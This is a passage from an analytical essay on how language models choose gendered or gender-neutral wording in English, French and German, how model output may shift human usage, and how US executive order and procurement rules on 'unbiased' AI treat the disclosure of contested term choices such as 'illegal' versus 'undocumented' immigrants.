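"Conservative bias" may be too strong a name for this. The test compares only the share of neutral wording, and a model could produce a low share by following common usage. Half of the names were gendered, and most people who know nothing else about Penelope would probably write "Penelope left her computer on". Watson and colleagues didn't compare the models with counts of human usage, so they can't separate a political lean from an accurate idea of what most people write. The instruction to be inclusive also nearly asks for the neutral form, which pushes the progressive results away from the others. The noun list includes "caveperson", "wingperson" and "cow herder" alongside "firefighter",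 so a model that chooses "caveman" may just be choosing the usual word.

The result still matters to someone who asks a chatbot to make a paragraph sound more natural and doesn't expect it to change "they" to "she". If the chatbot then said "they" was incorrect, it would be presenting one side of a dispute as a rule of grammar.

### Reminders and ordinary writing

A second experiment tested whether models change their wording when a prompt draws attention to it. Watson and colleagues varied the prompt, from the bare sentence to a question about the best word to refer to the person, and also added reminders. The table shows the approximate share of neutral wording for two of the models, calculated from the published regression estimates on the usual logistic scale. Text-davinci-003 is a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had post-trained on human preferences, and Llama 3.1 8B is a base model.

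| Model and wording | Sentence alone | Told that it is choosing a word | Told the person's preference | Told to be gender inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-davinci-003, nouns | 30% | 70% | 69% | 80% |
| Text-davinci-003, "they" | 5% | 32% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nouns | 28% | 45% | 39% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "they" | 4% | 8% | 80% | 7% |

Without a reminder, both models used neutral nouns far more than singular "they", which fits the different stages of the two reforms. Stating that Hayden uses "they/them" pronouns had a very large effect on both models. A general request for inclusive language hardly changed Llama's pronouns.

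Watson and colleagues call this inconsistency, and warn that a model may recommend inclusive wording and then not use it. Much of the gap is less troubling, because a model should write "they" more often after learning that someone uses it. Reminding the model that it is choosing gives better evidence of inconsistency, since the reminder doesn't ask for any particular form. The reminder for nouns listed all three forms, which could by itself make a rare word like "congressperson" more likely. But the reminder for pronouns listed none, and text-davinci-003's share for "they" still rose from 5% to 32%.

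The simplest comparison gives less support to the idea that models endorse gender-neutral language more than they use it. When the researchers asked which noun was most likely, instead of giving only the sentence, the estimated share of neutral nouns fell in eight of the nine models. Asking for the "best" word usually raised it again.

These models are old, and some newer ones do better with "they" when the text has already introduced it. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which covers 20 models, the best ones handled "they" correctly more than 90% of the time but rarely reached 50% on neopronouns (newly coined pronouns such as "xe"). When the text had not already introduced "they", it remained unlikely even in a fairly large model. Bartl and colleagues gave Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, sentences about "the athlete" and similar neutral nouns, and its probability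 for "they" in the next sentence was 88% lower than for "he".

### Languages in which nouns have gender

In French, German and Italian, most nouns for people are masculine or feminine, so a writer can't avoid choosing a gender just by changing the pronoun. The masculine is traditionally also the general form, so *les étudiants* can mean male students or students in general. Linguists call the general use a masculine generic.

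Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, counted masculine generics in six models' answers to everyday French instructions. The models used at least one in 27.6% of their answers when the instruction contained none, and in 78.6% when it contained one or more. These figures exaggerate the effect of the user's wording, because instructions that mention no people often lead to answers that mention none. As a share of all nouns for people, which is a fairer measure, masculine generics still rose considerably, from 54–59% after instructions without them to 77–80% after instructions with them.

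In two collections of answers by French speakers, masculine generics made up 61% and 65% of the nouns for people, slightly more than in the models' answers to the same kind of instruction. Forms that name both genders, such as *danseur·euses* for male and female dancers, made up less than 1% in both the human and the models' answers. The models therefore reproduced French usage fairly well by this measure. Doyen and Todirascu regard the result as a bias to correct, so they object to the usage itself.

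The objection depends on how people understand the masculine. Doyen and Todirascu cite a French survey in which people asked to name a celebrity named women more often if the question used inclusive wording. Results were more mixed in a German experiment, *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?*, in which participants filled gaps in sentences with first names. They were more likely to think of women when the masculine noun was plural or named a stereotypically female role, such as cat owner, and less likely when it was a singular "programmer". A rule that treats every masculine generic as neutral, or every one as exclusively male, would therefore be wrong for some nouns. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch* that few researchers have studied how German texts use these forms.

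German writers have several ways to include women and nonbinary people, such as putting an asterisk before the feminine ending, as in *Akademiker\*innen* ("academics"). Bartl and colleagues tested eight forms on a small German model. After all eight, including the purely feminine form, the model gave "men" a higher probability than "women" or "people" as the next word for the group. But the inclusive forms raised the probability of "women" and "people" compared with the masculine form. When the model wrote its own continuation, it mostly repeated the form in the prompt, and it favoured men less.

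### Arguments over the default

Supporters of gender-neutral wording want readers to picture women and nonbinary people as well as men. They can also warn of value-lock, in which a model preserves older wording. Both arguments favour "firefighter", which causes readers no difficulty. They are weaker for a word like "congressperson", which some readers find awkward. A model can often avoid that choice by writing "member of Congress".

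A person's stated pronouns are a different kind of reason to use "they". In *GRUFF*, a study of German pronouns, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) take the position that misgendering is impolite and harmful, and that models should respect people's identities. One can accept that a profile of Casey should use the pronoun Casey asked for without settling how common "they" is or should be. An opponent of the reform may still object to being made to write "they", and that objection has more force when a tool rewrites the opponent's own letter than when a model writes a profile for someone else.

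Accuracy is also a reason to avoid "he" when nobody has stated Casey's pronouns. A model that uses "he" adds information it wasn't given, just as Google Translate did when it turned a genderless Turkish sentence into one about a man. Using "they" or repeating the name avoids the guess.

One argument against a reform default is that people disagree about neutral wording, so a company that makes it the default for every user gives one side of a public dispute a great deal of help. Goldberg's question about who decides applies here too. A default can also mislead readers about common usage, particularly language learners, who may take a chatbot's writing as typical. That is a good reason for a model to answer accurately when someone asks which form is more common, but a weaker reason to write the most common form everywhere, since few people read something like a politician's profile to learn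 how often writers use "they".

Singular "they" can leave readers unsure whether a sentence is about one person or several. Neutral wording can also displease the people it is meant to include. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how people of different genders judged ChatGPT, many participants described its gender-neutral answers as "neutered" or vague. "They" can also misgender people. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *ProText* that transgender people, among others, may experience it as a slight if they have asked for "she" or "he".

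A developer doesn't have to choose one setting for everyone. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) identifies small sets of neurons in two open models that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or neutral wording. Switching off two of the sets could steer a rewritten sentence towards the third form. An ordinary setting or instruction would be simpler for most products, but the experiment shows that the default can be changed.

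### Following the user's wording

The obvious compromise is for a model to use the same forms as the user, though models often fail to do this. A model editing a letter, for example, would leave "chairman" or "chairperson" alone, and neither side could accuse it of favoring the other.

Kotek and colleagues commissioned 640 short English texts from 100 native speakers and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite them, once in a journalistic style and once to be funnier. When a text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in less than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added "he" or "she", usually following a stereotype about the person's job or title. In one text that used "they" throughout for a Mrs. Thompson, GPT-4o changed it to "she" everywhere except inside a quotation. "Mrs." makes "she" a reasonable guess, but the writer had chosen "they". In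 a few texts the models treated singular "they" as plural, and in one of them a neighbour called Mr. Jackson became a family.

Mewes and colleagues found a similar weakness in seven language models tested in German. The models almost never chose the neopronouns *xier* and *en* unprompted, but could repeat them after seeing them. Their accuracy dropped sharply once the text mentioned another person with different pronouns, even for "he" and "she". In most errors, they gave the first person the other person's pronoun. People answered the same questions perfectly. Mewes and colleagues cite a 2026 result that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, barely beat chance on the English version of this task. The largest model Mewes and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, so current systems may be more reliable.

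Copying common usage doesn't always give a model a suitable word. French, for example, has no established equivalent of singular "they". In *FairTranslate* (2025), a small Google model translated "they" as a plural more than 80% of the time when the noun it referred to was far away. When the noun was close and the prompt included instructions about grammar, the model used a singular pronoun but made it masculine or feminine. It wrote *iel*, a recent coinage, more often when the prompt also gave moral reasons for doing so. Translating "they" as *iel* preserves the English writer's meaning but uses a word that many French readers don't use themselves, while *il* or *elle* reads smoothly but adds a gender that the original left out.

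The user and the person described may also disagree about pronouns. If a user writes "he" about a colleague who has asked for "they", a model that copies the user misgenders the colleague, and one that corrects the user overrides a choice that may have been deliberate. A spelling checker with this information could flag the mismatch and let the user decide. That would suit a private letter, but a newspaper or an employer might reasonably set a stricter rule for what it publishes.

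Copying can also spread a form beyond the people who chose it. Schmidt and Hess's *Tackling the Generic Masculine* describes a loop in which German users write prompts with masculine generics, models answer in the same style, and the answers end up in the text that trains later models. Doyen and Todirascu's results support the second step, that models answer in the style of the prompt.

### A description that changes usage

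If people pick up wording from a model, its output becomes part of the usage it is supposed to describe. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that they do. It examines 824,634 podcast episodes, from 2017 to April 2026, in which people seemed to be speaking without a script. It compares how often speakers used words that ChatGPT overuses with a forecast based on other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

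In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared about 44% more often than forecast between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. In sports podcasts it was slightly below the forecast. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to the forecast, though the rise was clear for only 13. "Delve" later fell below its forecast in science podcasts too, after the press had made it famous as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models had started using it less.

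*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a more modest effect. The use of words associated with AI rose moderately in unscripted speech, but the increase for "delve" was not significant. According to the study, nobody can observe the same period without language models, and the models may have picked up words that were already spreading.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues avoids that problem. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which used one of two ordinary synonyms for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This shows that a chatbot can influence word choice for at least a few minutes, but not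 that the effect lasts or extends to "they" and "congressperson", which people may resist because the words have political associations. The decline of "delve" suggests that speakers avoid a word once they associate it with something they don't want to sound like.

An experiment on gender comes closer to the question, though it measured how people described others rather than which forms they used. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write career plans for imaginary graduates whose profiles differed only in name and pronouns. They counted the share of sentences that presented the graduate as independent or ambitious. This share was 11.7 percentage points higher for men than for women among students who worked without AI. The gap was 24.2 points with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to follow stereotypes, and 3.2 points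 with a neutral assistant. Each group contained only about 20 essays on men and 20 on women, so the difference between the neutral assistant and no assistant could be chance. If it is real, the neutral assistant also changed what people wrote.

An invented example shows how such influence could turn a small inaccuracy into a change in the language. Suppose that 40% of writers use a neutral noun and 60% a gendered one, that a model produces a quarter of all new text, and that people write the rest in the proportions they have been reading. If the model also writes the neutral form 40% of the time, nothing changes. At a temperature of 0.5, it writes the neutral form only 31% of the time, and the share in all new text falls to about 38%. A second model, trained on that text and used in the same way, brings the share down to 35%, so the neutral noun is declining even though nobody has argued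 against it. Training on an old corpus could have a similar effect. If people now use the neutral form 48% of the time while the model still uses it 40% of the time, the overall share is 46%, so the model slows the reform.

A widely used model can therefore describe usage without shifting it only if its output closely matches current usage, which developers rarely check. They could compare the model's wording with recent text written without AI, although such text is getting harder to find. Casey's stated pronouns don't raise this difficulty, because they stay the same however many other writers the model influences.

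## Disclosing contested choices: the US rule on "unbiased" models

A developer who has to choose between disputed words can at least disclose the choice. Goldberg asked researchers to do this in 2021, and since 2025 the US government has asked something similar of companies that sell it language models. A developer can publish a general policy, give documents to whoever buys the model, or put a note in the answer. It matters which of these a rule requires, because someone who reads only the answer won't see the policy or the documents.

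### Two principles and an exception

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty when good evidence is missing or conflicting.

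The second principle is ideological neutrality. A model must be neutral and nonpartisan and may not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. The order also forbids developers to encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers on purpose, with an exception for any that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

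A company can therefore sell the government a model with a built-in political judgment, as long as users ask for the judgment or can easily see it. Section 4 of the order supports reading this as a disclosure rule. It describes the second principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" and lets vendors meet it by disclosing documents such as test results or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). But grammatically, the exception applies only to the sentence about encoded judgments, not the one about manipulating responses, so an agency could argue that a slanted answer breaks the rule even if the developer has disclosed the slant.

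The clause is also limited to what developers "intentionally" encode. If a model uses a loaded term because the term is common in its corpus, nobody encoded it on purpose. The clause therefore restricts developers who correct usage much more than those who leave it alone, although, as Rogers argued, leaving a corpus alone is also a choice.

One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Anyone who wants an accurate picture of the past would object to that. But the order also condemns "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" without mentioning accuracy. This could cover a model that writes equal numbers of male and female nurses, even though a story about an invented nurse is not a factual claim about the workforce.

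### What vendors disclose, and to whom

The budget office explained how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on December 11. It repeats both principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

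- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more may ask for system prompts, especially those that tell a model what to do when information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". It may also ask which outputs the vendor filters, how the vendor tested for bias, and whether anyone changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. The system prompt is probably the most useful of these for a question of wording, because it could contain an instruction to prefer one term. But it isn't on the compulsory list, so an agency could meet the minimum without seeing such an instruction.

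By March 11, 2026, agencies had to change their purchasing policies so that contracts for language models would cover the principles, and set up a process for staff to report violations. New solicitations had to include such terms from the day of the memorandum. Agencies were to add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply it to them too.

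The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter dated May 8, gives the department's contracting officers a clause to put in contracts. The clause requires that, "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective", a model's default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias and fix what the government finds, at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment, suspend the model or end the contract. For now, the letter leaves out management and operating contracts because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

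The department's clause is stricter than the order in two ways. First, its rule on default answers doesn't depend on intent, so a model could violate it through a preference picked up from its training data. Second, the clause omits the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see, although the letter's definitions repeat it, so a contractor who announced a slanted default could still be in breach.

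The rule is still in force. The Pentagon told its buyers on October 20, 2026, that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it. The Energy Department's letter applies until the department replaces or cancels it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has moved away from the order's wording. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the GSA's March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that models followed the principles, while its June draft required them to ensure it. One trade group, quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), objected that many contractors "cannot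 as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" because they resell or run models that others built.

In the final version, the GSA dropped most references to the principles and the ban on partisan judgments, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, with formal rulemaking to follow. The order still applies to the agencies that buy through the GSA.

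### One pair of terms, four ways to answer

Suppose an agency employee asks a model how many people live in the United States without legal permission, and how that number has changed. The model could call them "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented immigrants". Critics of the first term say that only acts can be illegal, not people. Critics of the second say it makes breaking the law sound like missing paperwork.

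Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions these terms, so the table is an unofficial reading of both texts. This reading rests on the assumption that choosing between the terms can count as an ideological judgment, a phrase the order doesn't define.

| What the model does | Under the order | Under the Energy Department's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one term silently, because its corpus does | Probably allowed | Doubtful if it does so regularly |
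| Uses one term silently, because its developer chose it | Not allowed, unless users can readily find out | Doubtful |
| Uses one term and says why | Probably allowed | Doubtful |
| Gives both terms | Allowed | Allowed |
| Follows the user's term | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

If the choice of word isn't disclosed, the same answer can be legal or illegal depending on how the model came to prefer that word. An inspector can't learn this from the answer, and the developer may not know either. Suppose a base model uses the two terms equally often, and raters prefer answers that say "undocumented" 55% of the time. If β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the base model, is 0.1, the share of "undocumented" rises to about 88% after post-training, even though nobody decided that the model should favour the term. The order doesn't settle whether a developer who notices the shift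 and leaves it has encoded it intentionally.

If the model instead adds a sentence explaining which term it uses and why, the user can see the judgment in the answer itself, which fits the order's exception better than any document could. But few people want a note on terminology in every answer about immigration. A short label that the user can open would be less intrusive, much as a dictionary marks a word "offensive" without interrupting the definition.

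Giving both terms is legally safest, but it works better once than throughout a long answer. After writing "illegal, or undocumented, immigrants" in the first sentence, the model still has to refer to them in the second. It could write "these immigrants" or describe their situation each time.

Copying the user's term fits the words "prompted by", at least if using a term counts as prompting the judgment behind it. It less clearly fits the Energy Department's clause, since someone who types "illegal immigrants" may just be using a familiar phrase, not making an "explicit request for a particular perspective". The model also has no term to copy when the user uses neither, as in the example.

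A model that copies its users' terms could also fail a common test of neutrality. The memorandum suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics. An evaluator might ask how illegal immigrants affect wages, then ask the same about undocumented immigrants. A model that copies each term but reports the same findings would pass if the evaluator compares facts, but might fail if the evaluator compares wording. Comparing facts is better, because the truth-seeking principle applies whichever term the user prefers.

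### What developers publish

Developers' own policies also aim for neutral defaults. In a post on political even-handedness, Anthropic says that Claude ideally "should adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible", avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, and be able to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. In Claude's constitution, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the model, the company says it wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair, in a passage quoted in learntechmaury's *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*.

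OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among the rules of an earlier version. Together these resemble the Energy Department's clause in setting a neutral default and allowing a particular perspective for users who ask for one.

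Anthropic's list covers moral disputes, which the order's first principle doesn't. Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The order requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty only where information is incomplete or contradictory. People who argue over "illegal" and "undocumented" can agree on every fact about the immigrants, so better information wouldn't settle the argument.

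None of these general rules specifies which of the two terms a model should use. Anthropic's preference for neutral terminology would favour a third phrase, such as "immigrants without legal status", but the words "where possible" imply that a neutral term may not always exist.

It is also unclear whether publishing a policy makes a judgment "readily accessible to the end user". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes an earlier Model Spec whose length would deter most people from checking why an answer used a particular word. The legal scholar Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, contrasts OpenAI's document, written mainly for human readers, with Anthropic's, written mainly for Claude. Anthropic says it favoured precision over accessibility when writing its document. Both documents are public, and a journalist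 or a procurement officer can use them, but an employee with one question about immigration probably won't.

### Whose neutrality

The order itself shows how hard neutral wording is. It refers to "so-called" diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), calls it one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and uses "transgenderism", a word that many transgender people reject. If a model used this language unprompted to explain what DEI is, a fair test for partisan framing would flag the answer.

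Names of institutions raise the same problem. The administration prefers "Department of War" to "Department of Defense". Harper mostly writes "the Pentagon", and explains in brackets that "DoW" stands for the administration's preferred name. A model could do the same, but only because there is a third name that neither side minds.

A deeper objection is that a government that defines bias imposes a norm of its own. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Both are also subjects of research, and the word-vector studies of gender borrowed their method from a test that psychologists use to measure unconscious associations. Under the order's first principle, someone who asks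 what the evidence shows should get a truthful answer, but a cautious vendor might train a model to avoid the subject because of the second. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect from the opposite political direction, when instructions to reduce bias led models to deny real differences between groups.

The government can reply that it is only a customer, and that any buyer may specify what it wants. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. This is a fair point about the order's legal requirements, but companies may prefer to train one model for everybody, so the government's requirements could also affect other users. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic's work on even-handedness brings Claude into line with current political demands in the US, and cites answers that mention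 respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions". One phrase is weak evidence of a motive, since an even-handed model would have to be able to express that view along with others.

We may learn more about the rule's neutrality from how the government applies it than from its text. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, the policy researcher Hickok (2026) argues that officials have ignored evidence against Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. As of March 2026, agencies still used it widely, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Grok would fail both principles if these examples are typical of the versions that agencies use,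 which outsiders can't check. If officials enforced a neutrality rule against only some vendors, it would favour the politics of the others, even if its wording were balanced.

Officials also lack an agreed way to measure neutrality. In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy required benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and made them a primary criterion for buying models. The law article *Governance as a "Blocker"* criticises the strategy for leaving the criterion undefined. Dalton, a critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, called the deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge".

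### When the policy and the model differ

A published policy describes how a developer wants its model to behave, but the model may not behave that way. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and promises to report differences, for instance in the system cards it publishes with its models. OpenAI tested its models against an earlier Model Spec and found that they followed it significantly better than its best system of the previous May, but still saw "significant room for growth".

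Hickok thinks the memorandum makes such gaps easy to miss, because vendors supply their own test scores and decide how much detail to put in a model card. Hickok also objects that complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in dismissing them. That objection overlooks the separate reporting process the memorandum requires agencies to set up, but this process is for agency staff and may not help a member of the public who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot.

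Later documents partly address the problem of self-assessment. The GSA can run its own automated tests, and contractors must report within seven days a change that materially increases bias. The Energy Department's clause also requires tests, but it describes them as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes them.

If a vendor's policy is to give both terms in a contested pair, an agency could run a simple check by asking the model a thousand questions that contain neither term and counting how often the answers use each one. A result of 88% for "undocumented" would show that the model wasn't following the policy. The agency would only have to decide whether the vendor's description was true, not which term is right, and that is easier than deciding whether a model is neutral. The check would also catch preferences that the model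 inherited from its corpus or its raters.

### What disclosure can do

If no wording is neutral to everybody, vendors can't fully comply with a rule that requires neutrality, but they can still disclose their choices. When Anthropic announced Claude's constitution, it argued that publishing the document helps people tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour, make informed choices and give useful feedback. If people complain that a model keeps writing "undocumented", for example, they can argue with the policy if the developer intended that wording; otherwise the developer has a fault to fix.

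Buyers can do more with this information than users can. An agency that finds an instruction about immigration terms in a system prompt can add its own instruction, buy a different model or ask the vendor to remove the instruction. An employee may only be able to rephrase the question, and a member of the public may not know which model the agency uses. Disclosure to the agency therefore doesn't replace disclosure in the answer, especially when the model writes to the public on the government's behalf.

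Disclosure also doesn't make a choice acceptable. If a developer announced that its model always uses the most insulting term for some group, the choice would be transparent but still wrong. The order's exception, read by itself, would allow it.

Ratings of a model's answers also don't measure how readers react to a disclosure. The Decoder reports that two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 97% and 95% on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, which rates only the answers. Researchers could study readers' reactions by showing people with different politics the same answer about immigration, some with a note explaining the choice of term and some without, and asking how accurate and fair it seemed. A note might reassure readers who dislike the term, or draw their attention to a word they would otherwise have overlooked.
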